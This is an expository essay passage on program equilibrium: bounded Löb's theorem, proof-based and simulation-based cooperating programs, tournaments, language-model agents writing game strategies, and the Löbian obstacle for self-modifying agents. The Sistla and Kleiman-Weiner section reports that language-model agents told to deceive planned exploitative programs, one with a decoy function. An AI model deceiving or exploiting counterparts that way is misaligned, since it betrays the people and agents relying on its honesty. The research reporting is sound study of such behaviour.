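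When proof length is limited, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at internal necessitation, □A → □□A. Proving that a k-symbol proof exists usually takes more than k symbols, so each use of this step needs a higher limit than the last.

Critch avoids this by proving the implication once for all values of k. PA proves □[k]⊥ → ⊥ for each k separately, with checks that get longer as k grows, but it cannot prove the statement for all k at once, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Requiring a single proof for every k therefore rules out the trivial cases. It also keeps proofs short, because the general proof has a fixed length and adapting it to a particular k takes only about as many extra symbols as k has digits.

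### The bounded theorem

Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (journal version 2019) puts three conditions on the proof system. It must be able to express every computable function, represent the number k in about log k symbols (as binary notation does), and allow abbreviations within a proof.

The theorem also depends on how long a proof about a proof must be. Suppose that whenever A has a proof of n symbols, □[n]A has a proof of at most e(n) symbols, and that the system can verify this about itself. Critch expects e(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, since checking a line of a proof mostly means comparing strings.

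Now let A(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than e(c · log k) for every constant c. If the system proves

for all k, □[f(k)]A(k) → A(k),

then there is some threshold such that the system proves A(k) for all k above it. When e(n) is proportional to n, the condition on f is only that it outgrows log k.

The proof follows the ordinary one but also tracks proof lengths. It uses two lengths, g and h, that depend on k and lie between log k and f(k). The length g must outgrow log k, h must outgrow e(g), and f must outgrow h. The system proves each line below for all sufficiently large k.

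1. B(k) ↔ (□[g]B(k) → A(k)), for some formula B. This is the diagonal lemma with a parameter.
2. □[g]B(k) → (□[h]□[g]B(k) → □[f]A(k)). Joining the proofs takes g + h symbols plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f.
3. □[g]B(k) → □[h]□[g]B(k), because e(g) is less than h.
4. □[g]B(k) → □[f]A(k), from lines 2 and 3.
5. □[g]B(k) → A(k), from line 4 and the premise.
6. B(k), because line 5 is the right-hand side of line 1.
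7. □[g]B(k). The proof of line 6 has a fixed length, and adapting it to a given k adds about log k symbols, which for large k leaves it shorter than g.
8. A(k), from lines 5 and 7.

For DupocBot, A(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. The code gives the premise for all k at once, so the system proves that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold. When k is large, the version of this proof for that particular k fits within k symbols, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

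If two agents have very different limits, one may also be unable to state anything about the other within its limit. The source code of DupocBot(n) contains the number n, so if n has more than m digits, DupocBot(m) can't write down a statement about its opponent within m symbols. Critch therefore lets the limit depend on the opponent, so that an agent searches up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. G has to grow only a little faster than ℓ, for example as a multiple of ℓ². Any two agents that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation within this extended limit then cooperate with each other, however different their values of k, as long as both values are large enough.

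### What "large enough" means

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Below it, an agent plays its default move even in simple cases. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) illustrates this with CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. Against DefectBot, CupodBot(10) cooperates and gets 0, because ten characters are too few to write a proof that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

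The limit is on a proof's length in symbols, not on running time, and a search within the limit can take very long. Critch and colleagues write out code for a search that goes through strings of 100 printable characters in alphabetical order. There are 100^k strings of length k alone, so the search is infeasible at a limit high enough for cooperation. However, the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a heuristic search in an existing proof assistant would be fast enough, but it is an open question how far the two programs could differ in design before such a search failed.

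### Surprising outcomes

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot does against itself. After five minutes' discussion, around 95% wrongly predicted that the searches would run out and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that each program must prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end. The self-referential formula B in the bounded theorem replaces that chain with a single finite proof.

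The same theorem makes two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, just as two programs with the same rule and unlimited proof search do. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate, even though CupodBot looks like the more cooperative design because, if its proof system is sound, it never defects against a cooperator, while DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

Critch and colleagues apply this to companies and governments. Two institutions may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure the other will defect. Showing each other their procedures could then lead both to defect, so Critch and colleagues suggest that such institutions first adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know that they will". The application to institutions is only an analogy, because the proof assumes agents that can represent their own chains of reasoning and how much effort those chains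 take, and it is unclear whether a board of directors does anything similar.

The result still holds when the agents' choices are somewhat random. Suppose each of two agents cooperates with probability q if it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least one half, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these values are 0.80 and 0.81.

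Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself, even though two copies might seem bound to wait for each other forever.

Critch and colleagues list ten open problems, three of which are just to determine the outcome of a single match. One of these matches is DupocBot against CupodBot. They expected DupocBot to defect and CupodBot to cooperate, but could not prove it, because they had to reason about one program's search ending without finding a proof when the other program cannot prove that it ends that way.

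### A symmetry between cooperation and defection

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of that match for a particular proof system. It is PA with two extra constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom saying that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The system includes this axiom in both orders. They measure a proof's length by the number of symbols in it.

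Swapping the two constants throughout any proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms of PA don't mention the constants and the extra axiom turns into its other version. A statement therefore has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the statement with the constants swapped does.

Proofs refer to programs by code numbers, which do not change when the constants are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by an expression that takes a number shared by the program and its mirror image and uses the constants to fill in the two actions. Swapping the constants then turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

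When the two programs meet, DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. These statements are symmetric, so either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate, and CupodBot would have proved the falsehood that DupocBot defects. The proof system is sound, so neither finds a proof. DupocBot therefore defects by default and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0. This holds for every k.

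The argument works only if the symmetry is exact. In a system that fixed "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, a proof might be a few symbols longer than the matching proof about the opposite move, so for some values of k one program might find its proof while the other did not. The theorem does not rule out that this difference changes the outcome for all large k, though that would be surprising.

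### What soundness, completeness and Löb's theorem each decide

Duclaux and colleagues use soundness to show that searches fail. DefectBot does not cooperate, so there is no proof of any length that it does, and DupocBot(k) defects against it for every k.

To show that a search succeeds, they use Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a theory proves every statement that holds in all its models. This is a different sense of completeness from the one PA lacks. The statement "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)" holds in every model of their system, so it has a proof of some fixed length. Adapting that proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so DupocBot(k) finds the adapted proof once k is large enough. The theorem shows that the original proof exists but doesn't give its length, so the threshold for k is again unknown.

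Neither method works when a statement is true only if the search for its proof succeeds, as in DupocBot's match with itself. For such statements, Duclaux and colleagues use the bounded Löb theorem. Critch and colleagues had assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes work proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove, for their own system, that the work is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length. This much weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is about a power of log k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is still small compared with k when k is large.

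The theorem also refutes a claim by Critch and colleagues that their program DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Let A be "DIMCID defects". Adding a few symbols to a proof of A gives a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", since a false antecedent implies anything. If the proof of A is short enough, DIMCID will find the resulting proof and defect, making A true. By the bounded theorem, such a proof of A exists for large k. The argument does not depend on the opponent, so DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

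This is the spurious counterfactual of the 5-and-10 problem in a different game. DIMCID was meant to defect only in self-defence. But it justifies defecting by a claim about what would happen if it cooperated, and that claim is true only because it defects. CIMCIC avoids this because a short proof that it defects would make it cooperate, which works like a chicken rule. The refutation also settles another open match by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect.

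The Lean 4 formalization of these results has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language-model agents over about two months. About 96,000 lines went into the bound on the work needed to check a proof. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the formalization builds on needs to examine only ten definitions, because Lean checks everything else. The formalization decides 69 of the 78 possible matches among twelve programs, counting each program against itself.

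### A failed search may have no short proof of its failure

The other nine pairs depend on an unanswered question about the length of proofs. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects, but CupodBot cannot prove this within k symbols. DupocBot defects because its own search failed, and a proof of that failure can be longer than the search allows.

For a fixed k, the system can always prove the failure by exhaustive checking, but that proof is vastly longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues use a program they call AntiBot to show that a shorter proof is not guaranteed in general. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, so AntiBot defects, but the system cannot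 prove this in k symbols or fewer.

Some cases are harder to decide, such as DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. The search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove, within k symbols, that this k-symbol search fails.

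Any such proof would give the system a proof, about k symbols long, that it has no proof of a contradiction of up to about k symbols. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for each n without conflicting with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which concerns proofs of every length together. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open problem whether about n symbols are enough. If they are not, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot and gets a payoff of 3. If DupocBot's proof fits within its length limit, both cooperate.

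The outcome of CupodBot against CIMCIC, another match on the list of open problems, depends on the same kind of question. Both might cooperate, both might defect, or CupodBot might cooperate while CIMCIC defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove which conditions on proof length would lead to each outcome, but it is not known which conditions hold.

PrudentBot is affected most, because checking that an opponent defects against DefectBot often requires proving that a proof search fails. A version with a single limit k for both of its checks still scores 3 against CooperateBot, as intended. But if no short proof of failure exists, it defects against DupocBot and even against its own copy. Moving to PA+1, as the unlimited PrudentBot does, doesn't help, because the problem is the length of the proof and not a missing axiom. The natural repair is to set a far higher limit for the DefectBot check alone,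 which would leave room for the exhaustive proof but require an enormous amount of computation.

### When a longer search does worse

DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove in k symbols or fewer that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent cooperates but the shortest proof of this is longer than k symbols, DupocBot defects. Should an agent then search for longer than the agents trying to predict it?

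In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for up to n steps. If the agent has not finished by then, the predictor looks for a proof of at most n symbols that the agent will take one box. It puts the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the run or a proof shows that the agent will take one box.

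An agent that follows the chicken rule with limited searches needs a somewhat higher proof-length limit for its first search, which looks for proofs that it will avoid an action, than for its search for payoffs. This is because a spurious payoff proof and a genuine one combine into a proof that the agent avoids the action, and the combined proof is longer than either.

If the agent's limits are low enough, it finishes within n steps and the predictor sees its choice. The agent can prove this with a short argument about its own running time. It therefore proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one box and gets the million.

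If the agent's limits are far above n, it no longer finishes in time. If the predictor found a proof that the agent takes one box, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof that the agent does not take both. The agent's first search would find that proof, and the chicken rule would make the agent take both, so the predictor would have proved a falsehood. In a sound system, the predictor therefore finds no proof, and the closed box is empty. If the agent can search long enough to trace the predictor's whole search, it proves that the box is empty, so taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000. It therefore takes both.

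Every proof in this example is valid, and the agent makes the best choice given what it has proved. It loses $999,000 because it can work out the prediction before it chooses. Dropping the chicken rule does not help an agent that first works out what is in the box, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the box contains. The game in which a human writes 9 against a perfect predictor has the same structure, as does a Prisoner's Dilemma against DupocBot(k). An agent that first computes DupocBot's move will see that defecting gives a higher payoff against that move, so DupocBot will never prove that the agent cooperates.

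Two agents that both take one box can receive different amounts if only one of them has a short enough proof, which is arguably unfair. But any predictor that could exist has limited resources, and it can reward only the choices it can foresee. This general difficulty is sometimes called the limited predictor problem.

One proposed remedy is for the agent to think briefly, settle on a policy such as "take one box whatever I later learn about the prediction", and use its remaining time only to carry it out. The predictor can follow the brief first stage, so it fills the box. But the agent has to stop thinking before the predictor does, and it may not know the predictor's limit. If it stops too early, it may not have found the proof that one-boxing is better. In other problems, where identifying the better option takes a long computation, choosing early leads to a worse choice. The early policy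 could be to keep thinking in those cases, but then the agent must quickly recognise which kind of problem it faces. An agent could instead decide how long to deliberate, but that decision also takes reasoning, which the predictor has to be able to follow.

Another proposal extends updateless decision theory from observations to mathematical facts. The agent would work out the prediction but choose as if it had not, using its earlier beliefs about how the prediction depends on its policy. This works only if those earlier beliefs represent the dependence correctly, and nobody has a general method for ensuring that they do.

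Both remedies can also fail when the other player adopts them. Each agent gains by committing first, so each has a reason to commit earlier, when it knows less about its opponent. In the number game, two agents that both commit to 9 get nothing.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can avoid the question of proof length by running its opponent instead of proving things about it. Caspar Oesterheld gave a simple design for this in 2019, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends it. The program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move.

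When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it but has a chance ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, a program starts a chain of 19 simulations on average. The last simulation cooperates outright, the one above it copies that move, and so on up to the real players. Both therefore cooperate with certainty. This argument uses no proof system, so it doesn't depend on soundness or proof length.

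Besides being above 0, the stopping probability must be low enough to make defection unprofitable. Suppose that an opponent cooperates with probability c each time it runs. The εGroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 the opponent earns on average

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

This increases with c only if ε is less than one half. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 1.1, while one that always cooperates earns 2. If ε were 0.6, the defector would earn 2.2, so there would be no reason to cooperate.

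Unlike DupocBot, εGroundedFairBot is exploitable, since it cooperates with a defector with probability ε. Its simulation also shows only what the opponent did in one run, which may differ from the real move if the opponent randomizes. But simulation works on programs that are very hard to prove anything about, and Cooper and colleagues mention large neural networks as an example. A simulator with enough time also handles CupodTrollBot easily, because it can run CupodTrollBot's search instead of needing a short proof that the search fails.

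In a three-player game, if each program stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. When ε is below one half, this average is more than one and the process may never end. At ε = 0.01, it ends only about 1% of the time. Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this problem, but it can hide who defected first. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which one player is meant to punish whichever of the other two defects. If that player sees one of them defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether the defection was unprovoked or a punishment for the other's defection.

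Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and uses that count as its simulation depth. It passes shortened versions of the sequence to the programs it simulates, so their counts are smaller, and a program with a count of zero acts immediately. The process therefore ends with probability 1 for any number of players, and each program receives a whole history of simulated moves. With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player strictly more than the others could hold it to. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can sustain by comparing source code.

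## What has happened when such programs were built and played against each other?

Searching for proofs by brute force is too slow to be practical, so the programs people have entered against each other instead run the opponent, match patterns in its code, or use a language model to interpret it.

### Hand-written programs

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports the scores of 21 programs that each played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before, so a program that reached mutual cooperation in all 20 of its matches would have scored 40. The average score was about 29.

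The top three programs ignored the source code and chose at random. Random play did well partly because many of the other programs worked by running their opponent. If a random program cooperates in the simulation and then defects in the real match, it can collect 3. Luck also played a part. A commenter reran the tournament 100 times, and the order changed:

| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | How the program played |
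|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | at random, defecting 80% of the time |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | at random, defecting half the time |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | at random, defecting half the time |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | ran its opponent, and defected in every official match |
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | defected against everyone except CooperateBots |

The two programs that did best on average therefore based their moves on their opponents, but they hardly ever cooperated. Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots in the field, so it looked cooperative to any program that tested it against a CooperateBot. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time and scored 0 instead of 1. selbram had expected many opponents to copy the move they saw in a simulation, and had hoped to cooperate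 with them.

Another entrant adapted PrudentBot to use simulations instead of proofs. The program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that also ran simulations, and it finished with 25 points. The entrant had also removed the DefectBot test, the check that would have let the program exploit the three CooperateBots.

Nobody entered a program that searched for proofs, so the tournament is no evidence against FairBot. It does show how much the theorems assume about opponents, since they concern programs whose code determines their move. Even with unlimited time, FairBot would find no proof that a random program cooperates, so it would defect, averaging 2 points against one that cooperates half the time.

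A second tournament, in 2014, made simulation safer by replacing access to the opponent's code with a function that the organiser supplied. The function ran the opponent from any chosen history of play and stopped it after a set time. Eleven programs played 100-round matches, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per round. The lower-scoring half dropped out after each stage until one program remained or the survivors tied, and the organiser repeated the whole contest 1,000 times.

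CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third. All three simulated later rounds to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would. In 963 of the 1,000 repeats, these three met in the final and cooperated throughout. TatForTit won 32 of the other 37 repeats by defecting just before the end of its matches.

Simulation was easier here than in a single round. A program in round 98 can simulate what its opponent will do in round 99 or 100, and the chain of simulations ends when the rounds run out. A single round has no such end point, so εGroundedFairBot needs its small chance of cooperating outright. Repetition also allows cooperation without knowledge of the opponent's code. SimHatingTitForTat had the second-highest average score without running any simulations. It copied its opponent's last move and punished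 any opponent that had departed from this rule. The tournament therefore doesn't show how much of the cooperation was due to simulation.

### Language models that read and write programs

The 2013 entrants had trouble writing code that could analyze other code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could do better. They gave twelve models, all released by mid-2025, the source code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

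One version of the test removed comments and replaced class names, so that a model could not recognise a strategy by its label. Another replaced every name with a meaningless string. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
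| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models lost only a few points when the names were removed, so they were mostly following the programs' logic. They did worse on the 85 programs that used randomness. The test leaves out FairBot's main difficulty, which is predicting a program that is itself making a prediction, because the opponent always cooperates.

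In a further experiment, agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, and each program could, while running, read the opponent's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to use deception where it helped.

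The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

Every type of agent scored best against cooperative agents, so the cooperative agents were exploited, though only moderately. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the strategies, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often. One deceptive agent planned a Coin Game program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. The agent also planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, but left it out of the finished program.

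The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In a repeated game, an agent can respond to its opponent's past moves, so it has little need to analyse the opponent's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated which types would survive in a large population, using replicator dynamics, a model in which types that earn more than average become more common. If a type makes up a share x of the population and earns f on average, and the population average is F, then x changes at the rate x(f − F). In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

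A smaller experiment came closer to program equilibrium. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each separately wrote a program meant to cooperate with programs similar to itself. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. CliqueBot would have defected throughout, since the two programs had different text. But the instructions also suggested opening with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat if the comparison between programs was inconclusive, and tit-for-tat alone would produce similar figures.

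These agents' predictions about their opponents were informal judgements or pattern-matching in code, not proofs, and even the best model was wrong about one program in eight. FairBot's guarantee against exploitation doesn't hold when such errors are possible, because wrongly predicting cooperation would lead it to cooperate with a defector, just as proving a false theorem would.

### Strategies written in plain English

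Players may not need programs if a language model interprets the opponent anyway. In Glass (2026), *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, each strategy is a short document in English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's document and either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of the nine strategies acts as dictator towards every strategy, including itself.

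The value of receiving v is ln(1 + v), so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. With a sum of 60, taking everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, and sharing is worth 3.43 to each player. Two strategies that meet once in each role face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets about 6.9 if both share and 4.1 if both take. If only one shares, it gets 3.4 and the other gets 7.5.

A dictator who shares loses 0.68, and the recipient gains 3.43. A strategy therefore breaks even if it persuades one additional dictator to share with it for about every five times it shares. Mirror, which shares exactly when the recipient would share with it, had the highest score. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took came ninth.

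The runner-up took from any strategy that was generous to exploiters, including the one that always shared. Chivalry, which came third, treated each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. These two took from each other, though both had rules meant to support cooperation. An agent can therefore read another's strategy correctly and still refuse to cooperate because of how that strategy treats third parties.

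When Mirror meets its own copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. The language model chose sharing. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but that argument does not apply to Mirror because Mirror does not search for proofs.

Glass argues that judgement tolerates differences in wording, whereas proof-based cooperation is brittle because programs that behave alike can fail to recognise each other. CliqueBot is brittle in this way, but FairBots written in quite different ways still cooperate. The stronger argument for judgement is that it works on strategies that nobody could formalise. However, judgement also makes errors. The same model made both sides' decisions in each pairing, so the game doesn't test what happens when two players interpret each other differently.

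### Programs with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues included proof-based programs among their players, but no program ever ran a proof search. Instead, the researchers proved how each pair of programs would play, as part of the work that settled DupocBot's matches, and used the results to fill in a payoff table. They then took these theorems as given and calculated what would follow if players could choose such programs.

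The players choose among eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate their opponents. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. When every program can read its opponent's code, the game has three groups of equilibria. In one group both players always cooperate and get 2 each, and in another both always defect and get 0 each.

The remaining group contains a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses among three programs. The probabilities that make their payoffs equal are 1/2 for CooperateBot, 1/3 for OBot and 1/6 for EBot. OBot cooperates with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot is stricter and requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot. Both players cooperate 11/18 of the time, and each earns 1.5 on average.

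In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. Without some DupocBots, a player could gain by switching to a program that exploits the rest. Under replicator dynamics, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, and in most, it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, a program that cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.

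The results of DupocBot's matches against two of the simulating programs depend on whether a failed search has a short proof of its failure, which is an unsolved question. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it has none. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

They then gave all eight programs a probability distribution over possible opponents, the same partial information that the exploitable version of DupocBot had. A program's caution, α, is the total probability of acceptable opponents it requires before it cooperates. The amount of information, t, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 if it reveals nothing to 1 if it identifies the opponent.

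Some information about an opponent is useless for this purpose. Suppose each player can always find a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. A player whose move is not the best reply to the opponent's can then switch to an identical-looking program that makes the best reply, and the opponent will not respond because it sees no change. The only equilibria are therefore those of the ordinary game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. A player is in this position if the opponent has tested the player's program on a known list of cases that does not include the real match.

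In the experiments, full cooperation appeared suddenly once the signal was informative enough. Signals were based either on how similarly two programs behave or on how similar their code is. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for code-based signals. With α = 1, cooperation required complete information.

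Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of t where they cycled. A single threshold appears only if failed searches have no short proofs of failure. On the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs when t is high, but doesn't begin at one clear point. Duclaux and colleagues also do not prove that more information always helps. A more informative signal lets a program detect more defections, but also changes every program's input, and so may change how they all play.

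## Can an agent trust its own future reasoning if it cannot prove that reasoning sound?

An agent that writes its own successor, or rewrites itself, has better information than any player in those tournaments, because it knows the successor's source code and shares its goal. It may still be unable to prove that the successor is safe to run, because of Löb's theorem, the same result that lets two FairBots cooperate.

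### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent has a goal G and a proof system T, and it takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and hand control over to it.

If the agent could predict that the successor will take action b, it could look for its own proof that b leads to G. But the main reason to build a successor is that it will have more time or information, and the agent would have to do the successor's work in advance to predict its choices. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states it as a condition on any theory of trust: the agent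 must be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, by reasoning about the successor's general properties. Similarly, we can expect a strong chess program to beat us even though we cannot predict its moves.

The general argument for trusting the successor would go as follows.

1. If the successor takes b, then T proves "b leads to G", because that is the successor's rule.
2. If T proves "b leads to G", then b leads to G.
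3. So whatever the successor does leads to G.

The agent can verify line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 has the form □A → A, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves that b leads to G. The agent would have to find a separate proof for each action that T can prove leads to G. For every other action, it would have to prove that the successor will find no proof, and T cannot do that without proving its own consistency. This is the Löbian obstacle. If T is sound, the successor is safe, but the agent rejects it because the agent cannot prove that it is safe.

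The obstacle also applies to an agent's past reasoning. If an agent deletes a proof of A and keeps only a record that it proved A, it cannot in general infer A from the record.

Replacing PA with another ordinary system does not help. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of Löb's theorem for every theory whose axioms a machine can recognise and that contains a weak fragment of PA, in which induction is limited to Sigma-1 statements. This fragment can prove a formal version of the theorem, so even an agent limited to the fragment can work out that it faces the obstacle.

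### A chain of weaker successors

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Suppose the world is a program and the goal is for a certain alarm never to sound. Four agents, A3, A2, A1 and A0, reason in PA+3, PA+2, PA+1 and PA respectively.

A3 considers building A2, which will act only on a PA+2 proof that its action keeps the alarm silent. If PA+2 proved this of an action and the theorem were false, A2 would take the action and the alarm would sound after finitely many steps. PA+2 could then prove that the alarm sounds by tracing those steps, which would make PA+2 inconsistent. PA+3 has the consistency of PA+2 as an axiom, so A3 can rule this out and approve A2. The argument also covers A2's decision to build A1, since building a successor is itself an action that needs a proof.

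A2 approves A1 for the same reason, and A1 approves A0. A0 can still act on its own proofs, but it could approve another agent that reasons in PA only if PA proved its own consistency, which it does not. A0 could approve a successor that uses only a fragment of PA, but that would extend the chain by only a few agents.

Starting from PA+n allows n handovers before the agents are left with PA. An agent whose system includes every PA+n can choose any n, but it must choose at the first handover, and each later handover lowers n by one. An axiom that the next system is consistent is enough only because the goal is that something never happens. If the goal were that the alarm eventually sounds, each system would need the stronger axiom that the next system's theorems are true.

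An agent that rewrites itself every day would soon run out of levels. Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the agent that built it, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve.

### Ways around the obstacle that keep the proofs

The theories in the chain can get weaker forever. For example, let T_n be PA plus the axiom "if no number up to n encodes a contradiction in set theory, then T_(n+1) is consistent". PA can check the numbers up to n, so T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, and agents with the alarm goal can keep handing over indefinitely.

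These theories are consistent if set theory is. Suppose some T_n were inconsistent. Set theory could then prove that T_n is inconsistent, because the derivation of the contradiction can be written out and checked. But set theory also proves that if set theory is inconsistent, every T_n is consistent, because the added axioms are vacuous beyond the first contradiction. Set theory would thus prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

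The agents' theories still get weaker at every handover, and the method fails for goals that require something to happen. Suppose that an agent must ensure that someone presses a button, today or later, and that each theory proves that all the next theory's theorems are true. The agent can reason that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and that the successor can always find one because it can press the button itself. The agent can therefore prove that leaving the job to its successor achieves the goal. If every later agent reasons the same way, nobody presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved the general result that every theory in such an endless sequence is unsound. The theories may all be consistent, in which case the agents will never find a contradiction that reveals the problem.

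Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other main escape, parametric polymorphism, lets the agent and its successor use the same system. In one version, the system T is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms do not specify. For each property φ, T has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

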